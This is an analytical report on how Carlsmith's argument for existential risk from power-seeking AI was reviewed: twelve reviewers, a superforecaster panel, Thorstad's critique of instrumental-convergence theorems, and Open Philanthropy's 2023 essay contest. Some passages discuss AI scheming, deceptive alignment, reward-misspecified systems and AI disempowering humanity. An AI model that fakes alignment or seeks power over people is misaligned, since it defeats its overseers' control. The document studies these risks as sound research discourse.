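The reviews give more support to the way Carlsmith laid out the argument. Soares thought the estimate was much too low but called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". Garfinkel, whose own estimate was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's, found it "much clearer than almost all other writing" on the subject. Nearly every reviewer could point to the steps they disputed. The table shows that the sharpest disagreements concern alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so outsiders can read those parts of the exchange first.

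The reviewers' estimates also give some support to a weaker claim than Carlsmith's. Ten of the twelve put the risk of losing humanity's future within fifty years at 0.4 per cent (one in 250) or more. That might be enough for a funder to decide to spend something on the problem, but how much to spend would still depend heavily on whether the risk was 0.4 or 30 per cent.

One of the two exceptions may rest on a misunderstanding. The anonymous computer scientist put the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe far below 0.1 per cent. A journal editor could have asked the reviewer to clarify, but here the figure remains in the published table, marked as a possible misreading of the premise.

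The reviews also don't always concern the same event. Garfinkel wasn't sure which futures count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He said he could argue either way about the future in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, a world run by computer copies of human brains. Carlsmith agreed that a world in which people lose power through trades they freely made would be an edge case. Soares replaced APS systems with a broader concept of his own and warned that this might explain some of the disagreement.

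### Thorstad and the move into academic publishing

The lowest estimate in the table is Thorstad's, and it is so low almost entirely because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1 per cent and disempowerment at 0.5 per cent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his estimate would have been about 0.7 per cent, or 32,000 times higher. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning, doubted that any loss of power would be permanent, and thought Carlsmith should have given more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence. Garfinkel also found the argument for instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report.

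Carlsmith argued that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with faulty objectives will probably seek it in some situations. He later accepted part of the criticism, writing that high-level arguments for AI risk seldom look closely at how an AI's motives are structured or what it would consider before trying to grab power. He called his own report "somewhat guilty" of this and tried to do better in a later report on scheming, where an AI pretends to be aligned in order to gain power.

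The argument spread beyond Open Philanthropy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises. In June 2023 Thorstad concluded his criticism of Carlsmith in the eighth part of "Exaggerating the Risks", a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In 2025 Oxford University Press published Carlsmith's argument as a chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad.

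The reviewer who had put the risk at one in five million helped edit the academic volume in which the argument appeared. Editors often publish work they think is wrong because it deserves an answer. The chapter's inclusion is a sign that scholars took the argument seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they believed it.

Thorstad's answer is his 2026 paper, which takes the six premises from the chapter. He argues that writers on AI risk slide between three claims:

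1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

The argument depends on the third claim, but most of the support is for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people want money enough to rob a bank, and fewer want to rule the world.

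Thorstad argues that misalignment alone does not close the gap, because it comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To be dangerous in the way Carlsmith fears, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that this outweighed its concern about disempowerment. The known examples of AI systems with faulty goals are much milder. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad expects more capable systems, trained on most of human knowledge, to make fewer mistakes of this kind. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

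That test is weak evidence because a system's answer to a question may not match what it does when pursuing a goal. Thorstad himself points out that an AI planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. His distinction between degrees of misalignment is much stronger, and Carlsmith gives no detailed answer to it in his 2021 report.

The rest of the paper discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seems to prove instrumental convergence. They define the power of a state *s* as (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)], where V*(s) is the total reward that the best plan collects starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. They show that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent has more power where it has more options.

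A small example shows why this seems to bear on AI. Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. In four of them the best state is in the room, so an agent that cares about the long run will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland five times out of six, and the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either engineers therefore have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI, or a clever agent would see that the ten states are much the same, in which case we can't learn anything about shutdown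 by counting states either.

He also objects that agents do not get their values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this is not luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Training might shape an AI's values just as reliably.

These objections seriously weaken the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. They weaken Carlsmith's case for expecting power-seeking less, because it was mostly informal and he had tried to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a reward. They also fall well short of justifying the figures in Thorstad's review. If the arguments for a premise fail to establish it, we should be less confident of it, but putting it at one in a thousand requires good reasons to think it false. Thorstad offers some, such as the moral understanding of language models, and they would support a figure below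 Carlsmith's 40 per cent, but nowhere near as low as 0.1 per cent.

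## The superforecaster review of the power-seeking report

Open Philanthropy chose the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, so anyone who distrusted the funder had some reason to distrust the reviewers too. Its next panel consisted of superforecasters, who had qualified through unusually accurate predictions on other subjects in forecasting tournaments, regardless of their views on AI.

The project began in 2022 with the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed that autumn. It lists a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. That is $11,000 for each of the 21 forecasters on the original panel, though some of the money presumably paid for the company's own work.

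### How the panel worked

Ten of the 21 superforecasters had expertise in AI. In September 2022, each of them worked alone to answer nearly the same questionnaire that the earlier reviewers had filled in. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Some people from outside the original panel also added forecasts. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

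The questionnaire had one new question, about the multiple-stage fallacy. The question was whether the product of a forecaster's six probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly for the whole catastrophe, and in which direction.

Good Judgment published the written reviews under anonymous labels such as "AI Non-expert 6". Four forecasters, all from the AI group, kept their reviews private. They include two of the three people in that group who put the overall risk at 5 per cent or more, so readers cannot see those two forecasters' reasons.

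### What the forecasters answered

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Twelve earlier reviewers, median | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 72.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 13.5% | 5% |
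| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three of the argument's six premises taken together. Their May medians for these premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's 21. But their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 25.

The biggest difference is over disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40 per cent and the panel at 5. The panel also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, giving this premise 40 per cent to Carlsmith's 95. Carlsmith considered it largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing the panel's figure with his raises the product of the six medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

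Forecasters working alone gave overall risks from zero to 15 per cent, and five of the 21 gave 5 per cent or more. Knowing about AI did not make people more worried. The median was about 0.15 per cent in the AI group and 0.35 per cent among the others who gave a clear number. Some answers are hard to take seriously. One member of the AI group was certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that aligning them would be much harder, but gave only a one in 100,000 chance that they would do a trillion dollars of damage.

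Carlsmith made small changes to the table of individual answers after discussing them with Good Judgment. He averaged two sets of forecasts from one person, who had used two definitions of strategic awareness. For another forecaster, he replaced several entries of 0.01 per cent with wording closer to the written review, such as "Well below .5%". He disclosed the changes, and although editing data from a review of his own work invites suspicion, they had little effect. Restoring the second forecaster's original overall figure would lower the median from about 0.25 per cent to 0.2. The May figures are separate.

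### Why the medians don't multiply

The panel's overall estimate of 1 per cent is about five times the product of its six medians. This could happen without anybody making a mistake, because the median forecaster on one premise may be far from the median on another. Suppose three people estimate two steps at 100 and 10 per cent, 10 and 100 per cent, and 50 and 50 per cent. The medians multiply to 25 per cent, but the three people's own products are 10, 10 and 25 per cent, with a median of 10.

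For the twelve earlier reviewers and for the superforecasters working alone, the median overall answer was lower than the product of the medians for the premises, but after the discussion it was higher. Between 2022 and May 2023, the medians for the last three premises all fell, two of them steeply, while the overall median rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent. The published medians fit either of two explanations. New forecasters had joined, which may account for all of the change. Or people may have begun to estimate the whole risk directly and found it higher than their own steps implied, as the multiple-stage worry predicts.

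The 2022 answers are also little help in finding out what the forecasters would have said without the steps, because about two thirds of those who gave a clear overall number gave the product of their six answers. Among the others, two in the AI group gave overall risks far above the product of their own answers. One gave 15 per cent when the steps multiply to 0.4 per cent, and the other gave 5 per cent when the steps multiply to less than 0.01 per cent. Both seem to have made the error that Soares had described, since each apparently believed in a substantial risk that their step-by-step probabilities had almost eliminated.

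### The separate forecasts about AGI

Open Philanthropy had also commissioned forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecasts in May 2023 were a 12 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, the panel estimated a 6 per cent chance that loss of control over it would lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

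The 6 per cent and 1 per cent figures are compatible. Multiplying the 6 per cent by the 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4 per cent. That estimate covers 130 more years than the 1 per cent figure and does not require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps. A forecaster who expects AI to take power slowly could easily hold both views.

The panel's forecasts for 2070, 80 per cent for APS systems and only 40 per cent for AGI, are harder to reconcile. An APS system need only beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, a lower bar than general intelligence. Carlsmith accepted that this makes the two forecasts technically compatible, but he was not sure the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap.

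### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 and wrote that he had updated "somewhat", though not heavily, towards the panel. The reviews' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, particularly on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk lower than he did. He compared the panel's 1 per cent with the 5 per cent in his original report, but his published estimate had been above 10 per cent since May 2022, at least ten times the panel's.

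Carlsmith noticed that he could not consistently ignore the result. If higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. Suppose his estimate was 10 per cent and he thought it 80 per cent likely that the panel's would be lower. If a higher result would have raised his estimate to 14 per cent, a lower one should reduce it to 9, because 80 per cent of 9 plus 20 per cent of 14 is 10. So someone who really expected disagreement is justified in changing his estimate only a little when it comes. Carlsmith said he had not written down a prediction but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

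His reliance on the written arguments is less convincing, for a reason he raised himself. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage there. If so, their skill would show up in their probabilities rather than their reviews, and finding nothing new in the reviews would be a weak reason for him to keep his own estimates.

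### What a forecasting record covers

Superforecasters earned their name in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes hundreds of questions, mostly about possible geopolitical events more than a month ahead. The organisers could score those forecasts once the answers were known, but a forecast about 2070 can't be scored for decades, and may never be if humanity permanently loses control.

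Small probabilities are also hard to check. If a forecaster says 1 per cent on 200 questions, about two of the events should happen. If the true chance is 5 per cent, about ten will, which is enough to show the mistake. There is no set of a couple of hundred similar questions for AI catastrophes.

The nearest available test is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks forecast threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 1 per cent and the median specialist 6 per cent. The tournament also had short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

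| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, had already found that forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's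 experiment had improved by its second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

This weakens the panel's AGI forecasts, especially the 12 per cent chance by 2043. It has much less effect on the panel's estimate of catastrophe, because the panel already gave APS systems an 80 per cent chance by 2070. Raising that to 100 per cent, with everything else unchanged, would move the overall figure from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Fast progress could still matter indirectly, because the panel's low figure for disempowerment depends on governments and engineers correcting a failure, and they would have less time to do so.

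The tournament's other results don't show whether 1 per cent or 10 is nearer the truth. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extrapolated current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

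### Whether more argument would have helped

Carlsmith concluded from the panel and the tournament that superforecasters generally give lower numbers than he does "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A participant replied under his post that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged in any depth, and that "barely any arguing happened" in the participant's own subgroup.

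A smaller project funded by Open Philanthropy tested this directly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists worried about AI. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent.

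Lack of effort therefore does not explain the gap. Nor do views about whether powerful AI is coming, since both groups gave it about a 90 per cent chance by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems display dangerous abilities in practice. Carlsmith's report makes such an argument, so a panel of this kind was likely to give its conclusion a low probability.

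That should make readers cautious about the panel's 1 per cent, but it is not a reason to ignore it. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and forecasters who have learned to discount them may be applying a sound rule to an exception. The review can't settle whether AI is an exception, but the panelists were selected without regard to their views on AI, and after reading the report they found its early premises likely and still thought humanity would probably recover from a failure.

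### What the funder did with the answer

Open Philanthropy's spending suggests it wanted more than reassurance. It paid for the panel without controlling its conclusions, and published a result far below its own analyst's figure. In September 2023 it also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the 2022 tournament, which it had not originally funded. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". By then Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's later research.

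Open Philanthropy published the criticism but did not say in advance what answer from the panel would change its grants. The Future Fund had come closer to doing so when it announced a prize competition in 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier led the worldview work at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to lower this figure to 7 per cent, because a change of that size would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The superforecasters' answer to almost the same question was 6 per cent, but the Future Fund had closed by the time they gave it.

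## The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI. Almost any adult could enter, whereas the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report had been invited. The idea came from the Future Fund, the FTX-backed charity that had also started the superforecaster project.

### From invited reviews to prizes

When the Future Fund announced its own competition in September 2022, it said that outsiders had not scrutinised its judgements about AI enough. Many outsiders had already reviewed the reports behind those judgements. Nick Beckstead, who set the Future Fund's estimates, relied heavily on reports by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson. He found the reviews of Carlsmith's report "helpful to varying degrees" but said that none would have won a large prize.

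The blogger Nostalgebraist replied that critics would hold back until they knew why the earlier reviews had changed so little. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, had objected in his review of Davidson's report on the record of other technologies that its simple model was least reliable for the chance of AI arriving early, the figure the report was meant to provide. Dietrich Vollrath had put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Davidson answered that he had responded to every review in writing, and that the reviews were more favorable than Nostalgebraist implied. He thought they had shown that he was not missing a big consideration, even though some experts still disagreed. But he could not tell Nostalgebraist why the Future Fund was unmoved.

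The Future Fund's largest prizes, of $1.5 million each, were for analyses that moved either of two of Beckstead's estimates below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. He put the chance of catastrophe, given AGI, at 15 per cent and the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters could recommend prizes for essays that the Future Fund passed over.

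FTX went bankrupt that November, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a smaller replacement so that the entrants' work would not go to waste. Open Philanthropy dropped the superforecaster panel and the prizes for moving an estimate past a threshold. The new contest resembled another part of the Future Fund's contest, which had guaranteed at least six smaller prizes worth at least $195,000 in total.

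### The rules

Open Philanthropy (2023) set two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Each essay had to address one of them. The contest opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May. It accepted work published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize. Essays had to be at least 500 words long, and Open Philanthropy warned that it would find anything over 5,000 harder to engage with. It barred its own employees and their immediate families from entering.

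The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and it kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one judge's beliefs. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 per cent on the second. They screened out entries not made in good faith, chose at least 24 finalists and then picked six winners. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts.

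Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* also disqualified any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the sponsor. This is probably standard legal wording, but it is an odd condition for a contest that invited criticism.

### The winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries, and Schukraft announced the winners on 29 September 2023.

| Prize | Author | Essay | Conclusion |
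|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, so either it is further off or the markets are badly wrong. |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | The sudden rise in human abilities had causes peculiar to evolution and gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. |
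| $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | AI systems are very unlikely to end up faking good behaviour during training in order to pursue other goals later. |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Comparable classes of past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Training AI to imitate people probably does not threaten humanity's survival. |
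| $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Once we allow for uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's steps, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. |

Few people seem to have expected some of these choices. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* describes a site where authors could sell investors a share of their possible winnings. The listing for *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay by Bates (Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum), raised nothing at a valuation of $1,000.

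### What interest rates imply about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Such AI would bring extinction or enormous growth, and people who expect to die soon or become much richer have little reason to save. If many people expected either, savings would be scarce and borrowers would have to pay higher interest.

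The standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is r = ρ + σg, where g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption even over time. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and Davidson's explosive growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. At the end of 2022 the American government was paying a real rate of 1.6 per cent on 30-year bonds.

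The essay then allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. It combines Cotra's 2022 timelines, Davidson's 30 per cent growth and Beckstead's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and gets a 30-year real rate of 5.9 per cent, against 2.8 per cent if transformative AI never comes. A 50 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years would add 13 percentage points. Real rates in the data had never gone above 5 per cent.

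So either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are making an enormous mistake. Chow and his co-authors think the first is a reasonable starting assumption, because the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title) holds that prices already reflect what is publicly known. They estimate that anyone who knew better could find $1 trillion of mispricing in American government bonds alone. They suggest that readers who still believe in short timelines bet on rising rates, or borrow at low rates now to fund something useful, such as AI safety research.

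The argument is much stronger against very short timelines than against the views of Open Philanthropy's judges. In the model, a 45 per cent chance of AGI by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by about 3 percentage points, a 20 per cent chance by 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance by 0.5. Even without AI, the model's rate is 1.2 points above the actual rate, a kind of error that the authors say is well known. That error is larger than the 1.1-point effect, so a judge who thought AGI was 20 per cent likely by 2043 could accept the whole argument and change their view very little.

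Critics also questioned whether interest rates would respond as the essay assumes. Matthew Barnett, a commenter under Schukraft's announcement, suggested that news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a well-informed investor can't get rich by betting on short timelines, because the bet ties up money until the investor is dead or already too rich for the winnings to matter. If so, investors have little reason to correct the price, which the efficient market hypothesis relies on them to do.

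Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that someone betting on higher rates could lose if the market first moved the other way and forced them to give up the bet, or if AI killed everyone before other investors noticed. They argued that borrowing to spend now makes sense even if AI kills everyone that quickly. That is reasonable advice for a philanthropist, but one person can only spend so much, and moving the price of government debt would take a great deal of extra spending. Interest rates are therefore good evidence of what most investors believe, but weaker evidence of what the best-informed ones know.

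The essay later became an academic paper. Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, was still discussing the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025).

### Carlsmith's six premises with uncertainty added

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's six-step chain but adapts it to the Future Fund's question. That question assumes AGI, so Bates replaced the premise about timelines with a step about whether people would deliberately give an AI catastrophic orders. Bates added this step because the question concerned only AI that is out of control.

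Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7 per cent. The experts differed from the other respondents mainly on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed on this step.

The new part was a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first step at random, does the same for each of the other steps, and multiplies the six numbers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. Low answers have a large effect because the other steps can't make up for them. If one step is 10 per cent, the total can't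 be more than 10 per cent, even if every other step is certain.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of the simulated results, which is the wrong average because the Future Fund wanted fair betting odds. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 19.9 per cent, the fair odds are the ordinary average, 10 per cent, while the geometric mean is about 1.4 per cent. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on the winners, put the ordinary average of Bates's simulations at 9.7 per cent. Bates conceded that readers could dispute whether 1.6 per cent represented betting odds and said that the spread of results mattered more.

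Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, defended a version of the geometric mean, which has a good record when people combine different forecasters' predictions. He thought the real mistake was treating the steps as independent. If one respondent gives each of six steps 90 per cent and another gives each 20 per cent, their overall estimates are about 53 per cent and almost zero, which average about 27 per cent. If their answers are mixed at random, the average falls to under 3 per cent, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's low numbers. The pessimist may have had one reason for all six high answers, such as a belief that alignment is very hard, and mixing the answers loses that connection between them.

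The result also depends on Carlsmith framing his argument around the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, which Soares had already criticised. If Bates had used a model in which several things must go right for people to survive, the same low draws would have made survival look unlikely. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, another attempt to add uncertainty to Carlsmith's premises, reports that people who discussed his model thought it leaned towards optimism for this reason, but did not recommend simply replacing it with a pessimistic one.

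Bates's practical conclusions were more cautious than the headline. Bates suggested that most safety work worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether alignment is hard and whether people could contain a misaligned AI. These suggestions don't depend on which average is right.

### What Open Philanthropy said it learned

The announcement gives no reason for any individual prize. Schukraft wrote that the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more compelling than others, and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He added that a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. He praised the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament more highly than any of the essays, but it was not an entry.

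Chris Leong, a commenter, asked how much the contest had changed views at Open Philanthropy. Schukraft answered that the staff had no single view, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Another commenter asked whether any judge had changed an estimate in one of the ways listed in the rules, but got no reply there. Schukraft did not mention any grant that Open Philanthropy had made, stopped or resized because of an essay.

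An essay could win without changing many minds because the rules required six winners, and the judges only needed to find those six more persuasive than the other 129 entries. The Future Fund's thresholds would have tied its largest prizes to an actual change of mind, but the funder would have had to pay up to $1.5 million if it admitted that it was wrong.

### Complaints about the winners

None of the six winning essays pointed towards more worry about AI, and arguably all pointed towards less. Schukraft thought this unsurprising, since Open Philanthropy had wanted the best challenges to its views. But the rules rewarded changes of mind in either direction, and an essay arguing that the judges worried too little would also have challenged their views. One commenter listed work they thought had been overlooked, including Marius Hobbhahn's essay arguing that Cotra's method, with better inputs,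 gives earlier dates for transformative AI.

Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay, counted five winners on the risk question and only one on AGI by 2043. He said people who had written about timelines would have liked to know in advance if the judges were more interested in risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay months earlier and stood by it. He had not thought to enter the rebuttal in the contest, and regretted this after the essay won. He also complained that readers could not tell which of the winners' points had impressed the judges, so most of the authors' and judges' work would be wasted. Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choices despite its disclaimers. Sanders defended the interest-rate essay, saying that if AGI is coming soon, many people with a lot of money at stake are wrong, and that this is some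 evidence against AGI coming soon.

### An open contest compared with invited review

The contest let far more people take part than the review of Carlsmith's report, for which Open Philanthropy picked twelve reviewers and so heard only from people it already knew of or could find. But those reviewers had to answer the same questions about the same argument, which makes their disagreements easy to compare, while the contest's entrants chose their own subjects. No entrant had to identify flaws in Davidson's growth models, for instance, and none of the winners tried to.

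Judging was less open. When Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched the contest in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Thorstad asked for outside judges. He said that foundations offering scientific prizes normally put one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading specialists. Schukraft shared his worry about groupthink but replied that outsiders would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's views, which the essays were meant to change.

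That is a good reason if the prize is meant to help a funder learn, but Thorstad's design is better if the prize is meant to tell other people which essays are right. The published reviews of Carlsmith's report had no judge, and readers could decide for themselves who had won each exchange.

The public also saw much less of the reasoning. Carlsmith and Davidson had answered their reviewers point by point in public documents, and had sometimes conceded a point. Open Philanthropy encouraged entrants to post their essays but published no scores, judges' comments or replies. In November 2022 a commenter posting as Michael_Cohen, the name of one of the eventual winners, had proposed that anonymous reviewers comment on each entry and let its author respond before the final decision. The rules Open Philanthropy published the following March included no such stage.

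## Solicited review compared with journal peer review

Open Philanthropy announced its contest winners without publishing the judges' reasons, and most journals don't publish their reasons for accepting papers either. It had earlier published experts' criticism of its own reports in full, but none of those experts could have stopped a report from coming out.

A review can improve a text, decide whether it is published, signal its quality to outsiders and put expert disagreement on record. The table shows how far the reviews in each case did these things, with a typical journal in the last row.

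| Case | Effect on the text | Power to stop it | Whom it persuaded | Disagreement on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation, 2020 | Experts informed Carlsmith while he was writing | None | Cotra, who used his range | Interview notes, with no verdicts on the final range |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Roodman's main objection changed nothing, and Cotra never issued a final version | None | Few people, because the draft spread before the reviews did | A public folder of reviews, some added two years later |
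| Explosive growth, 2021 | Davidson rewrote part of the argument after Korinek's review | None | Davidson, who concluded that he had missed no big consideration | Eight reviews, some with replies |
| Power-seeking AI, twelve reviewers | No change to the six published probabilities | None, since the report was already public | Beckstead, only in part | Twelve reviews with replies and a table of probabilities |
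| Power-seeking AI, superforecasters | None | None | Carlsmith, "somewhat" | Everyone's probabilities, and 17 of 21 written reviews |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | None, since authors got no comments before the decision | Judges could only withhold a prize | The judges, a little | The essays, but no judges' comments |
| Typical journal article | Authors must satisfy the editor | The editor can reject it | Readers who trust the journal | Usually none |

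### What the reviews changed

Davidson's growth report is the clearest case of a review improving a text, because he marked beside Korinek's comments what he had changed. Davidson warns in the report's appendix that he had "updated significantly" since some of the reviews, so early reviews may contain complaints about passages that no longer exist. For example, Korinek thought the summary was unclear about where growth comes from in different models, and a note in the review explains that Davidson had since clarified it. Without such a note, a reader would need the old draft to know whether a complaint still applies.

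Open Philanthropy also hoped that the reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI would improve its next version. His biggest later revision was to raise his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The median estimate in the reviews he had by then was 2 per cent, so he was not simply moving towards his reviewers. A reviewer's argument may still have led him to raise the estimate, but his note about the change did not mention one.

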